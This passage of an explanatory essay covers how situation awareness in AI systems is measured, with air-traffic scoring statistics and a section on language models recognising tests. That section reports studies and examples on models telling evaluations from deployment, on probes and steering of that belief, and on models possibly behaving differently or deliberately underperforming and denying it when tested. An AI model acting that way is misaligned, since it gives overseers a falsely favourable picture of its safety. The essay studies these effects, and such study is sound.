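About 85% of the time that GPT-6.1 acted wrongly, it had all the facts right. The researchers found that this share grows as systems become more accurate, and they conclude that most wrong actions follow a correct reading of the situation.

That is true, but the share is high partly because GPT-6.1 rarely got a fact wrong. Even if its factual errors and its wrong actions were unrelated, it would have had every fact right in about 94% of the cases where it chose a wrong action. According to the table, it chose wrongly about 10% of the time when it had all the facts right and about 30% of the time when it had missed at least one. It evidently chose better when it read the situation correctly, though reading it correctly wasn't enough.

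The questions may also have left out something that the choice depended on. Li, Krishnan and Padman propose a check that doesn't involve the model at all. Take a group *S* of situations in which all the questions have the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient for that group only if

$$\bigcap_{s\in S}G(s)\neq\emptyset$$

which means that at least one action is right in every situation in the group. Suppose two traffic situations are identical except that in one of them a closed military area lies to A's left. If the tester never asks about the area, correct answers to all the questions can't determine whether A may turn left. A wrong turn would then be no evidence that the agent failed to use what it knew.

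The researchers generated situations that pass this check. Some models could read every fact and chose perfectly when they were given only the facts. When they had to do both from the agent's history, their accuracy fell by 20–45 percentage points. Ordinary code that combined the models' own answers chose the right action 96–100% of the time, so the models were failing to combine facts they could already read.

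In the simulated households, by contrast, telling one model its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. Much of what that model lacked was not covered by the factual questions.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Questions about self-locating knowledge concern a model's own position instead of the traffic. Rudolf Laine and colleagues published an early broad test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes it as having seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions and instructions. The tasks test whether a model knows facts about itself, can draw conclusions about its situation from them and can act on those conclusions. In one category, the model reads short excerpts of text and must say whether they come from a test or from ordinary use, which developers call deployment.

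Later research has concentrated on that last ability, known as evaluation awareness. Some of the evidence comes from unprompted remarks by models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place sentence during a retrieval test and suggested that somebody had put it there as a joke or to check its attention. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

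*EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured more systematically how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Twelve models read 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from real work. A record's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

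AUROC is useful here because models often answer "test" even when they are not being tested. In a side experiment with conversations based on real coding sessions, about half of the answers were "test". A model that correctly identifies every benchmark as a test may therefore just tend to answer "test".

The question's wording also had a large effect. On two sets of test records, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motivation behind the interaction, and more than 89% of the time when it was about the interaction's origin. Both answers may be sensible, since a benchmark can consist of realistic work. The researchers therefore chose the most effective questions for each model separately.

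These scores measure whether a model can sort records when asked, which is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. They also depend on models answering such questions honestly, which *EvalDetectBench* acknowledges nobody has tested. A model that deliberately did badly in tests might also deny recognising them.

Recognising a test matters because a model may then behave differently. Suppose an agent warns about 99% of conflicts when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate would be

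$$0.8\times 0.99+0.2\times 0.90=97.2\%$$

If it never mistakes real traffic for a test, it will miss 10% of conflicts in service, compared with 2.8% in the test. A test can also overstate the miss rate, because an agent might ignore a conflict if it concludes that the aircraft are simulated and nobody can be hurt. Questions about the traffic may make this worse, since a sudden quiz about flight levels mid-task is a strong hint that a test is under way.

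Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one advanced model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

### Reading activations

If a model's weights are open or its developer cooperates, researchers can look for a fact in the model's internals instead of asking the model about it. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether the text comes from a test. Unlike a question, a probe can't prompt the model to work out the answer.

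Heidari and colleagues built such classifiers for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they subtracted the activations $a_i^-$ for the evaluator prompt from the activations $a_i^+$ for the user prompt and averaged the differences:

$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right)\qquad\qquad s(x)=\frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

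The score $s(x)$ measures how far the activations for a new text *x* point in the "real user" direction. At the best layer, the scores distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the classifiers may partly detect those differences.

Each model produced 3,000 responses to questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Across individual questions, the activation score was almost unrelated to stated awareness, with a correlation below 0.19. This is some evidence that a model can represent a fact without stating it, but people taking an exam don't usually write that they are taking one either. The low correlation is also hard to interpret, because all the questions came from a test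 and nearly all the responses scored zero for stated awareness.

An intervention gives better evidence of a connection. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" end while the model was writing, statements about being in a test became more common. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. So this direction can influence what a model says, at least when researchers change the activations artificially.

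*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared activations, answers and actions in the same agent. The agent, based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The researchers asked it about the present, such as whether there was a wall to its left, and about the future, such as whether a move would hit a wall. They asked these questions separately from the agent's decisions, so the answers couldn't affect its moves.

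In three examples, the agent reported correctly that a direction was blocked and still moved that way. These cases are less convincing than the case of the broken search tool, because the question may have made the model check for a wall it had overlooked when choosing its move. The researchers also tracked the agent's preferred move while it was reasoning. This preference changed from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of the agent's reports about the current state remained correct. Misreading the grid therefore can't easily explain all of the agent's bad moves.

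Before the agent started to reason, the activation probes correctly identified in every case whether it held the key and whether the door was open, on states not used to train them. They also located the agent to within one cell 96% of the time. After reasoning, this location accuracy fell to 61%, but the agent's moves fitted the decoded state better than before. The size of that improvement is uncertain because measuring the fit also required a model of the agent's preferences. Before reasoning, this model predicted only 29% of the agent's moves, while guessing among four directions would get 25%.

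An agent may not use a fact that researchers can read from its activations. Okcu and colleagues pushed an agent's activations in a direction associated with a particular move, and the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. When they instead added a sentence to its written reasoning claiming that its second-choice move was correct, the agent nearly always changed its choice, unless it already strongly preferred another move. Other edits to the activations might have worked, but these results suggest that the text an agent writes can affect its next action more than a fact decoded from its activations.

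Observing behaviour is the most direct way to find out whether an agent uses a fact, but a single correct action could be luck or habit. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore edited stated policies and checked whether the agent's report and action both changed. The systems read the new policies correctly but acted on them in only 22–72% of cases.

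## What a partial awareness score can show

No test covers everything that matters in a situation, so every awareness score is partial. AISA's scores in the air traffic control experiments were partial because the program could not do 11 of the 57 monitoring tasks on the project's list. The 20 exercises also came from only four traffic scenarios, and the planned events included no storms or radio failures. The scoring rules counted misses but not false alarms. A test can also leave out one of Endsley's levels, as the eight questions for the simulated army commander did with projection.

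Tests of language models have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing models. One example it gives is a benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how a model copes with large numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that test builders state which aspects of an ability they have left out and measure the ability's components separately.

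### Which tasks to count

Coverage is the share of the questions or tasks that matter for a job which a system has any means of handling. For AISA it is 46 out of 57, or 81%. Suppose that a program with this coverage is right 95% of the time on the tasks it can handle. If the other 11 tasks count as failures, its score is

$$0.95\times\frac{46}{57}\approx 77\%$$

The 95% figure is right for an engineer checking whether the existing rules work, or for a controller who has a clear list of the 11 missing tasks and does them herself. Anyone who wants to know how much of the monitoring the program could take over needs the 77% figure, but it is calculated as if all tasks were equally common. If the missing tasks made up 5% of the work, the figure would be 90%, and if they made up 40%, it would be 57%.

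A score that counts only the tasks a program can handle can fall even when the program improves. If engineers automate four more tasks and the program gets these right 80% of the time, its score on the tasks it can handle falls from 95% to 94%, but its score on all 57 tasks rises from 77% to 82%.

A task that nobody tested is different from one the system can't do. The AISA researchers used nine of the 46 automated tasks in their comparison with controllers, which leaves 37 without a score. Let *a* be the accuracy on the tested tasks, *c* the share of all tasks that the researchers tested, and *u* the share that the program can attempt but nobody tested. The overall score *S* then lies in the range

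$$c\,a\;\le\;S\;\le\;c\,a+u$$

With *a* = 95%, *c* = 9/57 and *u* = 37/57, *S* could be anywhere from 15% to 80%. The low end is unlikely for AISA because the researchers had already run the other rules on recorded traffic, but the comparison includes no figure for those rules.

### Combining the indicators

The comparison produced separate results for five indicators, and there are several ways to turn the published counts into one number:

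| Method | Weight of conflicts | Machine | Controllers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool all 1,496 occurrences | 5% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Average the five indicators | 20% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Use conflicts alone | 100% | 87.2% | 79.5% |

The pooled figure makes the machine look nearly perfect because conflicts are rare. Marking a new flight on its label came up 533 times and conflicts only 78, so the label indicator has almost seven times as much influence on the score. A program that missed all 78 conflicts would still get a pooled score of 94.8%, even though a missed conflict can end in a collision and a late label usually causes only inconvenience.

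All ten of the machine's failures were on conflicts. Samardžić and colleagues blame the learned module and treat its accuracy as outside the scope of their paper. They still include conflicts in the comparison because detecting them is a crucial part of a controller's awareness. They were right to do so, since without conflicts the machine would have scored 100%.

The machine did better than the controllers on every indicator, so it scores higher overall with any choice of weights. But its lead ranges from less than one percentage point on labels to almost eight on conflicts.

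Equal weights are also common in tests of people. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, note that most SAGAT studies treat every question as equally important, although some errors are far more serious than others. Giving conflicts a larger weight would still let a high score on labels compensate for some missed conflicts. For a safety decision, it makes more sense to set a minimum for each indicator before the test and to publish all five results.

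### How much the counts can tell

The machine had no failures in the 120 occurrences involving restricted airspace. If its true failure rate were *p* and the occurrences were independent, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{120}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^{120}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{120}=2.5\%$$

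Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The controllers failed once in the same 120 occurrences, a rate of 0.8%, so the machine's perfect score doesn't show that it is more reliable than the controllers.

The most common formula for error bars gives a misleading result here. It estimates the standard error of a score $\hat p$ from *n* questions as

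$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which is zero when every answer is correct, as if there were no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data and found that it usually makes the error bars too small. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that also works for scores near 0% or 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise finds that Wilson intervals do well on small sets of right-or-wrong answers.

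For conflicts, the 95% Wilson interval is 78–93% for the machine and 69–87% for the controllers. The intervals overlap a lot, and they would be wider if they accounted for many cases coming from the same exercise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much such grouping can matter. One reading test for language models has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

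The grouping is probably severe for restricted airspace. Only the military scenario had areas that closed and reopened, so all 120 occurrences probably come from six exercises, with about 20 in each. If the correlation between outcomes in the same exercise is 0.1, the 120 occurrences are equivalent to about 41 independent cases, and the machine's failure rate could be as high as 7%. If all the outcomes in an exercise had to be the same, there are only six independent cases, and the failure rate could be as high as 39%. The data can't show which is closer to the truth, because there were no failures to check for clustering. Miller's correction doesn't help, since it also gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score.

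Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question when both have answered the same ones. The machine and the controllers faced the same conflicts, but the paper gives only the totals of 10 and 16 failures. These totals are compatible with two very different results:

| | No shared failures | All 10 machine failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller failures that the machine would have caught | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
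| Chance of so large a gap if both were equally good | About 33% | About 3% |

If the machine and the controllers never failed on the same pair of aircraft, the machine would be very useful alongside them, but there would be little evidence that it was better at detecting conflicts. If their failures coincided as much as possible, the evidence that the machine was better would be stronger, but it would have caught fewer than half of the controllers' failures. The researchers could show how often the failures coincided by publishing the result for each pair of aircraft.

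### Why false alarms must count

A score that counts only misses rewards a program for reporting as much as possible. Here are three invented programs that check the same 200 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 will really lose separation:

| Program | Conflicts reported | False alarms | Score if only misses count | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective | 9 of 10 | 3 | 90% | 75% |
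| Unselective | 9 of 10 | 81 | 90% | 10% |
| Reports every pair | 10 of 10 | 190 | 100% | 5% |

The selective and unselective programs get the same score, although one of them raises 27 times as many false alarms.

Choosing between the programs depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, the selective program's errors are as bad as *k* + 3 false alarms, while the program that reports everything produces 190. Reporting everything would then be better only if a miss were worse than 187 false alarms. But a controller who got 190 false alarms would soon stop paying attention to them and miss real conflicts too, so reporting everything might not be better even if a possible collision is that bad.

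Saner and colleagues found a way to penalise people for reporting things that hadn't happened. They tested 17 military personnel who were training to coordinate rescues. At each stop, the participants said how many incidents they knew of and then answered questions about each one. The researchers multiplied the average score on these further questions by

$$1-\frac{|\text{incidents reported}-\text{actual incidents}|}{\text{actual incidents}}$$

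Someone who reported four incidents when there were three would therefore lose a third of their score. The average score fell from 0.27 to 0.21 with this correction, but part of the drop came from excluding the question about the number of incidents.

This correction is too crude for a conflict detector. A program that missed one conflict and falsely reported another would still report the right number of conflicts, so its score would not drop at this step. The program that reports all 200 pairs would have its score multiplied by −18. Checking each alert against the pair of aircraft it names is better.

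### Whether the score measures awareness

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this standard to tests of AI agents and describes several kinds of evidence that a test meets it. The test should cover the whole of the property, agree with related measures but not with unrelated ones, and predict performance in real use. With a machine, testers can also damage the system on purpose and see whether the score drops.

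The content of AISA's test has some merit because the researchers took their task categories from an existing analysis of controllers' work. But they tested only nine tasks, and for the label indicator, the machine's task differed from the controllers'. Repeating the test wouldn't fix these problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is meant to measure.

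Researchers cannot assess whether most of AISA's results agree with other measures, because a correlation requires both measures to vary and the machine scored 100% on four indicators in every exercise. They would need to test several versions of the program, some better than others, and compare the versions' scores with another measure, such as an expert's rating of the alerts.

The other measure should also have a different format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. So if two sets of yes-or-no questions about traffic rank programs in the same order, the match may partly reflect how well the programs handle yes-or-no questions.

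Anyone deciding whether to use the program most needs to know whether its awareness score predicts its performance. People's awareness scores predict their performance moderately well, but in the quiz for language-model agents, the model that did worst on the tasks got the highest score. AISA's second experiment suggested that the machine's messages helped controllers with some conflicts, but it didn't show that a higher awareness score leads to more help, because it didn't compare programs with different scores.

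Researchers could easily test any knowledge base by deliberately damaging it. Suppose an engineer deletes the cleared level of one flight in four. The program should then fail on about a quarter of the questions about whether flights are following their level clearances, while its answers about current flight levels should stay the same. If the engineer delays the radar data by 10, 20 and then 30 seconds, errors about climbing aircraft should steadily increase. If the score doesn't change, the awareness test probably isn't measuring the program's information about the present traffic.

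Removing information is a more precise test for a machine than for a person, because the engineer knows exactly what is missing and can put it back. But a plain list of flight levels would also score lower if someone deleted entries, so a lower score shows only that the answers depend on the information. Meertens and colleagues also recommend measuring how well an ability survives disturbances.

### Whether people and machines share a scale

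The machine's 87% and the controllers' 79% on conflicts look like two points on one scale of awareness. For that to be true, the test would need what psychologists call measurement invariance. This means that a person and a machine with the same amount of awareness, θ, have the same chance of answering any given question correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\theta,\text{person})=P(\text{correct}\mid\theta,\text{machine})$$

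There is good reason to doubt this. A database stores the flight levels that a person has to remember, but without access to the radio it can't detect that a pilot sounds confused, which most people notice easily.

Suppose that a controller gets 70% of flight-level questions and 90% of radio questions right, while a database gets 100% and 0%. The winner then depends on the mix of questions:

| Flight-level questions | Radio questions | Controller | Database |
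| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 18 | 2 | 72% | 90% |

The scores in the middle row are equal, but it would be odd to call the controller and the database equally aware of the traffic.

The two scores also support different guesses about topics the test didn't cover. A licensed controller who does well on conflicts can almost certainly read a weather report and deal with an emergency, because she has passed training in both, whereas a program that does well on conflicts may have no information about either.

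Samardžić and colleagues compared only results, and a rule and a person can reach the same result in different ways. Their comparison therefore doesn't support their statement that it "proves that artificial and human SA share the same logic". Psychologists who compare animal species have long faced a similar problem. They adapt one task, such as pulling a string, to the bodies of different animals, and still disagree about whether the versions measure the same ability. Meertens and colleagues, who describe this work, expect comparisons between machines and living things to be the hardest of all.

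It is much easier to compare outcomes, such as how many of the 78 conflicts the controllers and the machine each identified at least two minutes in advance. If both are scored by the same rules, the comparison would be useful to an air traffic control service, and it doesn't require a common scale of awareness.

### Which claims a partial score supports

*EvalSafetyGap* advises researchers to state how they will interpret and use a score before they treat a difference as evidence of ability. This is especially important for broad claims. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews criticism of benchmarks presented as measures of general capabilities, and reports that this description badly misrepresents what the tests can show.

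Claims about consciousness go further still. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024) distinguishes the information-processing side of awareness from subjective experience, and says it is less controversial that a machine could have the first.

The table applies these limits to AISA's results. "Never" means that no partial score could support the claim by itself, however high it was.

| Claim | Does the score support it? | Reason, or further evidence needed |
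| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine passed on 68 of the 78 conflicts in these exercises | Yes | This is the recorded result under the researchers' criterion |
| It produced the required messages in the other 1,418 occurrences | Yes | This is also a recorded result, but it does not count unnecessary messages |
| It will detect about 87% of conflicts in the same airspace | Only with further evidence | New exercises with representative traffic, and intervals that allow for grouping |
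| It detects conflicts better than controllers do | Only with further evidence | The same criterion for both, results for each pair, and false alarms |
| It can take over the monitoring | Only with further evidence | Tests of all 57 tasks in real time, with a minimum score for each |
| Programs with higher scores are safer to use | Only with further evidence | Several programs whose scores predict results in new traffic |
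| It is aware of air traffic in general | Never | The score says nothing about the tasks and situations left out |
| Its awareness is equivalent to a human controller's | Never | Equal scores can come from different abilities |
| It is conscious | Never | The questions test what the system does with information, not whether it has experiences |
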